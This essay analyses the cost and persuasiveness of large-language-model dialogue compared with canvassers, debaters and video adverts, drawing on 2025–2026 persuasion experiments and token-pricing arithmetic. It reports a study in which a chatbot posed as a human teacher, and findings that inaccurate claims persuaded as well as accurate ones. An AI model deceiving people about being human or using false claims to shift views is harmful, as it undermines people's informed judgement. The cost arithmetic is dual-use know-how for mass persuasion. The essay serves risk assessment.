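# Cheap one-to-one AI dialogue at scale and what it means for assessing persuasion risk

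## What changes when a persuasive conversation no longer needs a person?

A campaign trying to change people's minds can repeat an advert more easily than a conversation. Once a thirty-second advert exists, the campaign can run it a million times and pay only for the slots. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) cites YouTube's own estimate that a month of unskippable adverts would reach 42 million people. A canvasser, who goes door to door or stands in the street to win votes or donations, speaks to one person at a time. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

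Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now hold persuasive conversations, and in text they do so more persuasively than the experts in that study. Researchers disagree about how serious a risk this is. Much of the disagreement is about what a conversation can do that an advertisement cannot, and why such conversations used to be scarce.

### What a conversation adds

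The writer of a fixed message has to guess the reader's objections, but in a dialogue the other person states them. Chen and colleagues give an example from an experiment in which a model argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. The participant first objected about money, saying that colleges should give priority to residents who had contributed. The model asked why the participant thought these students had not contributed, and added that many had grown up locally and that their families often paid local taxes. The participant accepted some of this, but then objected that the students were not legal residents and that other people had gone through the proper channels. A leaflet about taxes would not have addressed that objection. The model replied that many of the students have no legal route open to them while they are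 in high school, and the participant accepted its offer to explain why.

A single transcript is weak evidence, but conversation also had an advantage on average in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Some British adults read a 200-word argument by OpenAI's GPT-4o, while others discussed the issue with the same model. The discussion moved opinion 41% further. Some of that gain may come from length, since a conversation of several turns can include many more facts than a 200-word argument.

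Such conversations were scarce because they took up people's working time. The champion debaters in the 2026 study took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, a generous rate meant to get their best effort, and the median persuasive conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. That comes to about £33 in wages to talk to one person, and holding more conversations doesn't shorten the time each one takes.

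### Fixed and marginal cost

A campaign's fixed costs are what it pays once, however many people it reaches, such as the cost of filming an advert or writing and testing a script. Its marginal cost is what it pays to reach one more person. A television advert has a high fixed cost and a very low marginal cost. Canvassing has a modest fixed cost for training but a high marginal cost, because each extra conversation adds another quarter of an hour of somebody's pay.

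AI lowers the marginal cost of dialogue. Chen and colleagues put the inference cost (the computation that produces the model's replies) at about five cents per conversation. Some fixed costs remain. The team based its instructions to the model on the training materials from earlier canvassing experiments, then ran four pilot studies and read the transcripts to check that the chatbot was following them. Training the model itself was enormously expensive, but the company that trained it spreads that expense over all its customers. A campaign that rents the model therefore has costs like an advertiser's, with some spending up front and little for each additional conversation, whereas a canvass has to pay for a person's time in every conversation.

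The second marginal cost, though, is getting each person to start talking, and cheap computation barely reduces it. The campaign might have to advertise, pay the person or knock on their door, and it incurs this acquisition cost again for every new listener.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of why both costs matter in a 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In Zaller's model a message has to pass two steps before it can change an opinion. First the person must receive it, which means both meeting it and understanding it. Then the person must accept it. (A third step, sampling, concerns surveys: people answer a pollster from whichever accepted ideas happen to come to mind.)

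Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare quote Zaller's rules for how people receive and accept messages. The more engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to receive messages about it. People resist arguments that clash with their existing leanings, but only to the extent that they know enough to notice the clash. Persuaders therefore have trouble reaching the people who would be easier to move, because those people pay little attention to politics and seldom hear the message. People who follow politics closely hear nearly everything but are harder to persuade because they know what to reject.

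Twenty years later, in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) judged that the core of the model still worked and credited its main ideas, including the two steps, to earlier research. He also acknowledged that the book had missed some things, such as that some opinions, like hatred of taxes, are hard for leaders to shape. He took seriously Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. So even a message that passes both steps may change a survey answer without changing a vote.

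For a chatbot to persuade someone, the person must start a conversation (exposure), and the conversation must change their view (acceptance). The probability of persuasion is the probability of exposure multiplied by the probability of acceptance given exposure.

*people persuaded = people contacted × share who converse × effect per conversation*

Chen and colleagues placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a chat with a bot. It reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The team assumed a lasting effect of five percentage points per conversation, which would mean five more supporters for every hundred people who chat. Multiplying the reach, the share who chatted and the assumed effect (8,253 × 0.009 × 0.05) gives between three and four people persuaded.

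That calculation doesn't include the price of the model's replies. At five cents each, the 73 conversations cost less than four dollars, and making them free would not have persuaded anyone else. Cheap inference lets a campaign start with more people, if it can also afford to find them. A more persuasive model would help, but only up to a point, because even a bot that converted everyone it talked to would have won over just 73 of the 8,253.

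*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. The argument is about digital content in general, but the Meta figures fit it well.

The terms of the product are not independent. People who accept an invitation to argue with a chatbot are not a random sample of those who saw it, and by Zaller's rules the politically engaged among them should be harder to persuade. Chen and colleagues noticed a similar pattern when they compared transcripts, in which their paid survey participants seemed more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than the people who arrived through Meta.

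### How researchers measure the effect

To show that a conversation changed minds, researchers need to know what the same people would have thought without it. They cannot observe that, so they randomly assign participants to a persuasive conversation or a control group. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike, and a later gap between their average answers is the treatment effect. The control group usually does an activity too. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, it watched a video on an unrelated subject. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, it chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, so that simply talking to a chatbot could not explain the gap.

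The size of the gap depends heavily on how support is measured. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) offered participants five answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement, then counted any support as 1 and every other answer, including indifference, as 0. On that measure, four newer models raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points on average, against 13.5 for a short campaign video. The models' result is easy to interpret as 20 more supporters in every hundred people, after subtracting anyone the conversation put off. Researchers need this kind of figure to calculate the cost per persuaded person, which is total spending divided by the net number of people moved.

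Both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues instead asked people to rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and compared the averages. A ten-point shift on such a scale could mean that everybody agreed slightly more, or that one person in ten moved from total opposition to total support, so it doesn't show that 10% of people changed sides. This mistake is easy to make because Hackenburg and colleagues also report these shifts as "percentage points". Even a single experiment can yield very different-looking numbers. The first experiment by Chen and colleagues in 2025 found an effect of 0.36 on a five-point index of three questions, and of about 13 percentage points on one of those questions when they recoded it as yes or no.

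To compare results across scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25, a 10-point shift is 0.4 standard deviations. A yes/no question that splits people evenly has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so a shift of 0.4 standard deviations is 20 points. The conversion can also mislead, because a given shift looks bigger on questions where people's answers were already close together.

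Asking people how persuasive they found a message is no substitute for any of this. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed the political persuasion risk of its o1 model. Earlier research had found that these ratings rarely track real changes in attitude.

The gap between survey experiments and field experiments is bigger. In a survey experiment, researchers recruit people, usually pay them, and show them the message or the chatbot. Participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average. That suggests real interest, but they had already set aside the time. A field experiment randomises people in ordinary life, for instance by household, and can count everyone the campaign tried to reach, including those who never opened the door.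 When it counts all of them, it measures the last two terms of the product together.

Campaign contact and advertising tend to have much smaller effects. *Don't Panic Yet*, a sceptical paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, relies on Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments on them. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Opinions on single issues seem easier to change. Hackenburg and colleagues point to field experiments in which long conversations with canvassers produced lasting changes in political attitudes, which is a large part of the reason to take automated conversation seriously.

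Nobody has a reliable way to convert results between the two kinds of experiment. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in their survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advert. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Given this disagreement, any forecast of votes based on a survey result should have wide error bars.

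### Persuasion, manipulation and the dispute over scale

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because participants in the 2026 experiments were almost entirely unable to tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate, and a treatment effect measures only the change in opinion.

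One view of the risk is that the cost of human labour was an unplanned safeguard, which is now disappearing. Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, argues that governments and parties once had only slow, blunt tools such as school curricula and broadcasting, so they largely had to accept public opinion as it was, whereas very low marginal costs now let them choose it. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes the same change more optimistically, as a chance for poorer campaigns to offer personal contact that once took large budgets and staff. The opposing view is that the main constraint was always attention, not labour. Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to keep consuming little political news and lasting change in mass opinion to remain difficult. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part. Chen and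 colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48–$74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for advertising, which supports the first view, but they also found chatbot persuasion much harder to scale, which supports the second. Both sides could accept that a conversation costs five cents. They disagree about what share of people will converse, and about whether a persuader still has to find them when hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week.

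## What does an AI conversation cost, and is it as good as a skilled person's?

Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a conversation costs five cents, but both the models and their prices have changed since then. We can update the estimate by multiplying the prices AI companies publish by the conversation lengths Hackenburg and colleagues recorded. They also tested how well AI argues compared with the people it might replace.

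### What the model's side costs

AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that may be a whole word or a piece of one. One hundred tokens make about 75 words, according to a rule of thumb that the investment firm BOND attributes to OpenAI. Output (the text the model writes) usually costs about five times as much as input (the text it processes).

In the policy experiments, the median persuasive conversation had six turns. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, or about 390 tokens, so six replies come to about 2,340 tokens of output.

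The input is bigger, because the model has to process the whole conversation again before each reply, including its instructions and its own earlier messages. Assume that the instructions take up 500 tokens and that the person writes 45 words, or 60 tokens, at a time. The model then processes 560 tokens before its first reply. Each later turn adds another 450, for the model's last reply and the person's answer to it. Over six turns the input adds up like this:

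*560 + 1,010 + 1,460 + 1,910 + 2,360 + 2,810 = 10,110 tokens*

Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on general sale, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, the conversation costs about 17 cents, with 8.1 cents for input and 9.4 cents for output. The companies' small models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, both cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. That is an eightieth of the frontier price, so the same conversation costs about a fifth of a cent.

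A campaign could lower the frontier figure through prompt caching, a discount both companies offer on text the model has already processed. Rereading stored text with Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. Storing the text costs a little more than ordinary input, but the total could still fall to about 12 cents. Using instructions of 2,000 tokens instead of 500 would add about 7 cents to the undiscounted price.

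Hidden reasoning makes the estimate less certain. Many models write "thinking" tokens before they answer, which the customer also pays for. Zou (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight such models on tasks like competition maths and coding. On the same query, one model could use ten times as many thinking tokens as another, and in 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total. If Fable 5.2 wrote 1,000 hidden tokens before each reply, the persuasive conversation would cost about 41 cents. The AI persuaders that Hackenburg and colleagues tested began replying in under a second, so they probably did very little hidden reasoning.

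Speech costs more than text. OpenAI charges five cents per active minute for its voice model, GPT-Live, and two cents per minute on standby. A 14-minute spoken conversation would cost at most 70 cents.

### How fast the price is falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen thirteenfold a year. For example, in January 2025 a model could score 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline slows from 66% a quarter when an ability is new to 32% a quarter two years later.

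Other measures show much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected posted prices from 86 providers and found that the price of any one model fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for improving model quality, prices fell by about 52% a year, well short of the 92% implied by a thirteenfold drop. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

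For persuasion, the faster estimate is probably the better guide, because a campaign can switch to the cheapest model that argues well enough. Growth in tokens per task should also matter less, since people will read only so much text in a chat. But Roodman and Bye measured maths, science and games of skill, and nobody knows whether the price of a given level of persuasiveness has fallen at the same rate.

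Anthropic's prices allow a rough check. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the AI persuaders in the experiments, costs $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, so the six-turn conversation costs 33 cents. With the newer Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 and $20, it costs 9 cents. Frontier models are getting cheaper too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price 20% below Fable 5.1's.

Further price cuts will matter less and less to a persuader. Another thirteenfold fall would take the price of a conversation with a frontier model from 17 cents to just over one cent. That would save a large campaign a substantial amount, but 17 cents is already tiny compared with the cost of paying a person to hold the conversation.

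### What a person costs

The canvassers' £33 per conversation reflects a generous hourly rate, so a fairer comparison might start with low-paid workers. The researchers paid participants from Prolific, an online crowd-work site, about £12 an hour. A persuader on that wage would cost £2.80 for the same 14 minutes.

| Persuader | One conversation | One million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna) | $0.002 | $2,200 |
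| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.09 | $87,000 |
| Frontier model (Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra) | $0.17 | $174,000 |
| Voice model (GPT-Live) | up to $0.70 | up to $700,000 |
| Crowd worker at £12 an hour | £2.80 | £2.8 million |
| Canvasser at £140 an hour | £33 | £33 million |

The frontier model is roughly 20 times cheaper than the crowd worker and more than 200 times cheaper than the canvasser. These wages cover only the minutes spent talking. A real canvass also involves paying for training, supervision and the time between conversations.

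Hiring enough people is a further obstacle. A million 14-minute conversations take about 233,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for around 130 people. To hold them all in the last two weeks before a vote, a campaign would have to find several thousand people, whereas with a model it would mostly need a big enough account with the provider.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The low cost of AI dialogue would matter little if the AI argued badly. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant discussed one of ten British policy positions by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, all instructed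 to persuade by providing information.

The team recruited five classes of human opponent:

| Human persuaders | Number | Selection, preparation and incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Ordinary Prolific users |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, competing for a tiered prize pool |
| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters, with about five practice conversations each |
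| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Debaters who returned after losing to the AI and trained with a coaching tool |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, the issues seven days in advance, and the same prize pool as the selected laypeople |

The experts had a good chance to do well. They could choose their issues and research them beforehand, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have said at key moments.

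The AI was more persuasive than people in every comparison. Across the first two experiments, it moved opinion by 13.9 points on the 0–100 scale, relative to the control group. It beat laypeople by 8.2 points, canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The lead over debaters was 6.0 points when the researchers compared them only with the AI in the same experiment. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later.

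Persuaders within the same class differed little in skill. After allowing for chance, the estimated standard deviation between them was only 0.7 points, so a debater would need to be more than six standard deviations better than the average debater to match the AI. Each debater held only about 18 conversations, so the experiment could have missed an exceptional debater, but there is no sign in the results that a campaign could close the gap by searching harder for talented people.

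Paying more than ten times a crowd worker's wage also seems to have added only about one point to the effect. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points relative to the control group, and the figures for laypeople imply an effect of about 6 points. The comparison is loose, because the two groups took part in different experiments and the canvassers were working outside their usual setting.

### What happens when the AI has to slow down

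The AI could send 294 words almost immediately, while the debaters sent 54 words in 95 seconds. Its lead might therefore have come from better arguments or from more of them. To find out which, the researchers added a constrained AI that had to keep to the debaters' pace.

Slowing it down was easy, but getting it to write short messages was harder, since some models kept overshooting the target length and others undershot it. The team therefore corrected the average instead of each message. Every day it gave each model a new target:

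*next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)*

Here E is the average length of the debaters' messages, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations completed. If the goal is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment, its target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. By the end, the constrained AI averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per message.

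The constrained AI also lost its lead over the coached debaters. Both were less persuasive than the unconstrained AI, by 4.2 points for the constrained AI and 4.1 for the debaters, which is effectively a tie. So an AI that writes at human speed is about as persuasive as a champion debater who has trained against it, which is impressive but not superhuman. The experiment limited length and speed together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

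The researchers think the advantage comes from claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims and the constrained AI about 12. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Under the constraint, ratings of argument strength and of how much people felt they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoying the conversation fell by roughly half as much, and the constrained AI seemed more human to participants.

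The average number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, and for the same share among the human groups alone. Inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no statistically significant difference in persuasive effect between AI and humans.

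This part of the evidence is weaker than the throughput test. The researchers assigned the limits on length and speed but not the number of claims, so persuaders who made more claims may also have differed in other ways. The 89% figure also describes group averages, which vary less than individual conversations. Even if the number of claims matters, the reason is unclear. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

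The human conversations don't support the possible objection that people persuade best by means other than facts, such as stories, shared values or careful listening. In 71% of them, the persuaders said they had relied on methods like these more than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-heavy ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

### Cheaper, and with more in it

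Longer replies from human persuaders cost more because they take more paid time. At the debaters' pace, writing 294 words would take over eight minutes. Six such replies would take about 52 minutes and cost around £120 at £140 an hour. This slightly overstates the time needed, because the debaters' 95 seconds included reading and thinking as well as typing. Few participants would be willing to wait that long for the replies.

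Longer replies add only cents to the cost of an AI conversation. At frontier prices, six turns cost about 6 cents with 55-word replies and about 17 cents with full-length replies. The full-length replies came with roughly 25 more claims and 4.2 more points of persuasion.

In a text chat, at least, the AI is cheaper than a canvasser and no less persuasive. These results therefore give a campaign little reason to make the usual trade-off of paying for skilled people where quality matters most and automating the rest. But the results come from frontier models, and the experiments don't show whether a conversation costing a fifth of a cent would work as well. One of the six models was GPT-4o, from 2024. Today's small models may well match it, but that would need to be tested.

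Human teams could narrow the gap in throughput by preparing their text in advance. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written replies, and the human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for an answer. A campaign worker who pastes in prepared paragraphs could send far more claims per minute, but each conversation would still need a paid person to choose the paragraphs.

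### Asking for money

People can change their answers on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, others talked to one of 18 canvassers, and a control group talked about something else. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had worked well in earlier research.

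Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. This is slightly higher than the "nearly 3x" in the first version of the paper. The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and the average gift among those who gave was about 13 pence larger.

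An AI conversation costs far less than one with a canvasser. The median conversation lasted ten minutes, so at £140 an hour, a canvasser's wages came to about £23 for an extra 6.6 pence raised. Five turns with a frontier model would cost about 14 cents. But no canvasser could earn back that wage from people with £1 to give, and the participants were giving away money that the researchers had just given them. Fundraising in AppcoUK's real campaigns for the charity is a different job, because it means asking strangers for much larger sums of their own money. Those campaigns raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each.

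Linch (2026), writing for the research organisation Forethought in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, similarly argues that the paper overstates its donation result, because gifts of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence of how people ordinarily give. The article defines persuasion broadly, including relationship-building and mass persuasion as well as debate. On that definition, Linch's best guess is that AI is still between a median human and a median professional, largely because its visible effects in the world look smaller than the experiments would suggest. Linch also acknowledges that experiments may understate what the models can do, partly because ethical rules limit what researchers can try.

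The objection about stakes seems right. The donation study shows that the AI's lead extends beyond questionnaire answers, which many earlier studies couldn't show, but not that a charity could replace its canvassers with AI.

### How far the comparison reaches

All the conversations took place in text, which probably put the canvassers at a disadvantage, because they work face to face, where voice and facial expression may matter a good deal. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this possibility but point to two findings that make it less likely, though neither settles how canvassers would do in person. In earlier research, political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and adding attentive, nonjudgmental listening to video conversations didn't make them more persuasive.

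The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Much real persuasion happens between friends, or between a doctor and a patient. An AI that is more persuasive than an unfamiliar canvasser may not be more persuasive than someone the listener trusts. The researchers didn't test salespeople, negotiators or politicians either.

The AI's lead held in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants, so it doesn't depend on one type of person. But all the participants had volunteered for online studies, and people who would never agree to such a conversation might respond differently. Six full-length replies add up to more than 1,700 words, which is a lot to read from a stranger about public policy, and the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour for their time. Over 14 minutes that comes to £2.80 per person, around 20 times the price of a frontier model's replies.

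## What does it cost to change one person's mind?

A campaign that pays £2.80 for someone's time and 17 cents for a model's replies has bought one conversation, and most conversations don't turn an opponent into a supporter. To find the price of a changed mind, the campaign has to divide what it spent by the share of conversations that worked:

*cost per persuaded person = (acquisition cost + inference cost) ÷ treatment effect*

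Both costs are per conversation. If a conversation costs $3 in all and raises support for a policy by five percentage points, gaining one supporter takes 20 conversations and costs $60.

In this formula, the number of people "persuaded" is the net gain in supporters. Suppose that 30 people in a hundred would back a policy if nobody talked to them about it, and that 35 back it after a conversation. The formula counts five people as persuaded, whether five came round or eight did and three others turned against the policy. Nobody can tell which people the conversation persuaded. The count also depends on what researchers treat as support. Chen and colleagues included only agreement, so moving someone from indifference to mild agreement added one to the count, but moving someone from strong opposition to indifference didn't change it.

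Persuading someone about a policy doesn't necessarily change their vote either. The team refers to a cost "per vote" and to "net new votes", but its surveys asked about policies. Someone can come to favour lower tuition for undocumented immigrants and still vote for a candidate who opposes it. The formula also leaves out fixed costs. These hardly matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people, but a small campaign could spend more on them than on the conversations.

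### A chatbot against a campaign video

The only published estimate of this cost for AI dialogue seems to be by Chen and colleagues, and its treatment effect comes from an experiment they ran on Prolific in December 2024. They divided 5,198 people into four groups. The control group watched an unrelated video. A second group watched a three-minute film in which a teacher described undocumented students who did well at school but couldn't afford college. The researchers picked this film because it had been very persuasive in earlier research. The other two groups chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which introduced itself as an AI in one group and pretended to be Nicole, a teacher from El Paso, in the other.

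The canvassing-based instructions told the model to keep each reply under 60 words, use language a 13-year-old could follow, name the feelings it noticed in the other person, and try something else when an approach failed. It also had prepared rebuttals to three common objections, such as the worry that lower tuition would encourage illegal border crossings. The median participant typed about 99 words. The model wrote about 258, roughly a seventh of what the AI persuaders wrote in the British experiments.

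The chatbot and the film did about equally well, raising average support by 0.36 and 0.35 points on a five-point index. When 3,412 of the participants answered again five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Having the chatbot pretend to be human made no detectable difference at either time.

The researchers based their cost calculation on the yes/no version of the tuition question. They describe the effect as about 13 percentage points straight after the conversation and about five points five weeks later. Their appendix reports larger effects for that question, falling from 15.5 points to 6.9 for the chatbot and from 15.7 to 7.0 for the film. The main text may instead be giving the chatbot's averages across all three questions in the index, which are 12.4 and 5.3. All the published costs use five points, and using 6.9 would lower the chatbot's cost by a little over a quarter. Sampling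 error alone leaves a range of about four to ten points around the 6.9.

A three-minute film is much longer than most political adverts, so in March 2025 the team ran a second experiment with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants, used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and covered three policies. On tuition, the chatbot raised support by 20.3 points and the advert by 19.1. For the one conservative position, opposing a $15 minimum wage, the figures were 12.5 and 9.7. On letting transgender people use the restroom that matches the gender they live as, they were 6.0 and 9.8. Averaged over the three policies, the chatbot and the advert were within a tenth of a point of each other on the yes/no measure. On the full five-point scale, the advert had a small but statistically significant lead.

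A conversation of up to eight minutes did no better than an advert of a minute or less. This is surprising if dialogue is powerful because it can answer objections, although newer models have since beaten a campaign advert. On this result, a chatbot is cheaper than an advert per person persuaded only if it costs less to put in front of people or if more of its effect survives outside the survey. The second experiment had no follow-up, so the five-point lasting effect comes from one policy and the older of the two models.

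### Paying people to start talking

A survey experiment already has an audience, but a campaign has to pay to find one. To find out how much that would cost, Chen and colleagues tried three ways of recruiting people.

In February 2025 they spent $199.74 on Meta adverts that invited people to talk to a chatbot for nothing. The adverts reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything. The cost works out as follows:

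*$199.74 ÷ 55 = $3.63 to start each conversation*

*$3.63 + $0.05 for inference = $3.68*

*$3.68 ÷ 0.05 = $74 per persuaded person*

The cost was high mainly because more than nine in ten of the people who clicked left without typing anything. Each click cost 31 cents, so if everyone who clicked had talked, and had been as open to persuasion as the survey participants, changing one person's mind would have cost about $7.

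A month later, in the trial with a response rate of about 0.9%, the team offered a $1 gift card. It spent $96.35 on adverts and $168 on gift cards. In 59% of the chats, the person never replied to the chatbot's greeting. The remaining 102 conversations cost $2.59 each, or $2.64 with inference. At 0.05 persuaded people per conversation, that comes to $53 per persuaded person.

The team gave out 168 gift cards, but only 102 people typed anything, so at least 66 cards went to people who had said nothing. Paying only those who typed could have lowered the price of changing one mind to about $40. But counting a single typed message as a conversation is generous, because the effect in the survey came from conversations in which the median participant took four turns. If only the 73 people who typed at least twice count, each conversation cost $3.67 and the price goes back up to $73.

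On Prolific, the third route, a conversation costs about $2.39, including the participant's payment, the site's fees and inference. That works out to $48 per persuaded person.

The five points come from the survey experiment. The Meta trials measured the cost of starting a conversation but not participants' opinions. The trials were also tiny. With a count of only 55 conversations, chance alone could easily have produced 41 or 72 instead, which would have put the price anywhere from $56 to $98.

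Inference accounts for 1% to 2% of the cost on all three routes. Free computation would save five cents per conversation, or $1 per persuaded person, since it takes 20 conversations to persuade one person. Even the 17-cent conversation with a frontier model would add only $3.40. Replacing a paid human saves far more. At £33 in wages per conversation and the same five-point effect, a canvasser would cost £660 per persuaded person, not counting the cost of finding people to talk to.

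### How the advert came to cost $100

The comparison with advertising requires the same two figures, the price of showing someone an advert and its effect on them. Chen and colleagues chose YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip, because they work much like television adverts and their prices are public. According to Google's data, they cost $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. Political practitioners who had bought advertising in the 2024 election cycle gave a much higher figure of about $50 per thousand. The team used this higher figure, which works out to about five cents per view.

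The film's lasting effect in the survey was also about five points, but participants had to watch it and were told to pay careful attention, unlike people waiting for a YouTube video to start. To allow for this, the team used the 12 experts' guesses of how much of the effect would survive. The median guess was 14%, but the team used the lowest, 1%, reasoning that campaign effects in the real world are often minimal and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion.

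*5 points × 0.01 = 0.05 points, or one person in every 2,000 viewers*

*2,000 views × $0.05 = $100 per persuaded person*

The paper has since come out in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, with small changes to its figures that don't affect the argument. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version gives a range of $48–$75 for chatbots instead of $48–$74, and Simon cites the same range. The advert still costs $100. The number of participants in the first experiment is now 5,150 instead of 5,198, matching the total of the four groups in one of the preprint's tables.

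### What happens when both get the same discount

In this calculation, the advert keeps 1% of its survey effect and the chatbot keeps 100%. Chen and colleagues warn that they could therefore be overstating what the chatbot would achieve. If both instead kept 14%, the experts' median, the lasting effect would be 0.7 points.

| Method | Cost of one conversation or view | Published cost per persuaded person | Cost if both keep 14% |
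|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta recruits | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta recruits offered $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |

The ranking reverses, because an advert view at five cents is between 48 and 74 times cheaper than a conversation. The 14% figure has little to do with this. The chatbot and the film had the same effect in the survey, so any discount that applies equally to both cancels out, leaving only the difference in the price of exposure.

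The chatbot therefore costs less per person persuaded only if it keeps at least 48 to 74 times as large a share of its survey effect as the advert does, depending on how the campaign recruits. If adverts keep 1%, chatbots must keep about half to three quarters of theirs. Once adverts keep more than about 2%, a chatbot can't be cheaper even if it keeps its whole effect. The lowest expert guess was 1% and the median was 14%, so the published ranking holds only near the bottom of the experts' range.

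The $100 figure combines the most pessimistic view of what adverts achieve with the highest estimate of what they cost. At Google's listed prices, an advert that keeps only 1% of its effect would cost between $5 and $16 per persuaded person, well below any of the chatbot figures. Combining the two assumptions is a reasonable way to be cautious about advertising, but it makes the chatbot look good.

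Arguably, more of the effect should survive with a chatbot than with an advert. Many people look away from an advert while they wait for something else, whereas someone who has typed several replies to a chatbot has paid attention. The experts answered a question only about YouTube adverts, so there is no good reason to think that 14% is right for both.

The argument is strongest for Prolific. A campaign that recruits there would pay the same kind of participants in the same way as the experiment did, so it should get about the same effect. But it could also pay those people to watch the film, and they would presumably watch as attentively as the survey participants did. The chatbot has no price advantage in that case, because with the film the campaign would pay for less of each person's time and for no inference.

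The cost argument for chatbots is weaker on Meta. People who came through the adverts seemed less willing to engage than the survey participants, and many sent only one message. If the chatbot were half as effective with them as with the survey participants, it would cost $106 to $147 per person persuaded, more than the advert even under the assumption least favourable to advertising.

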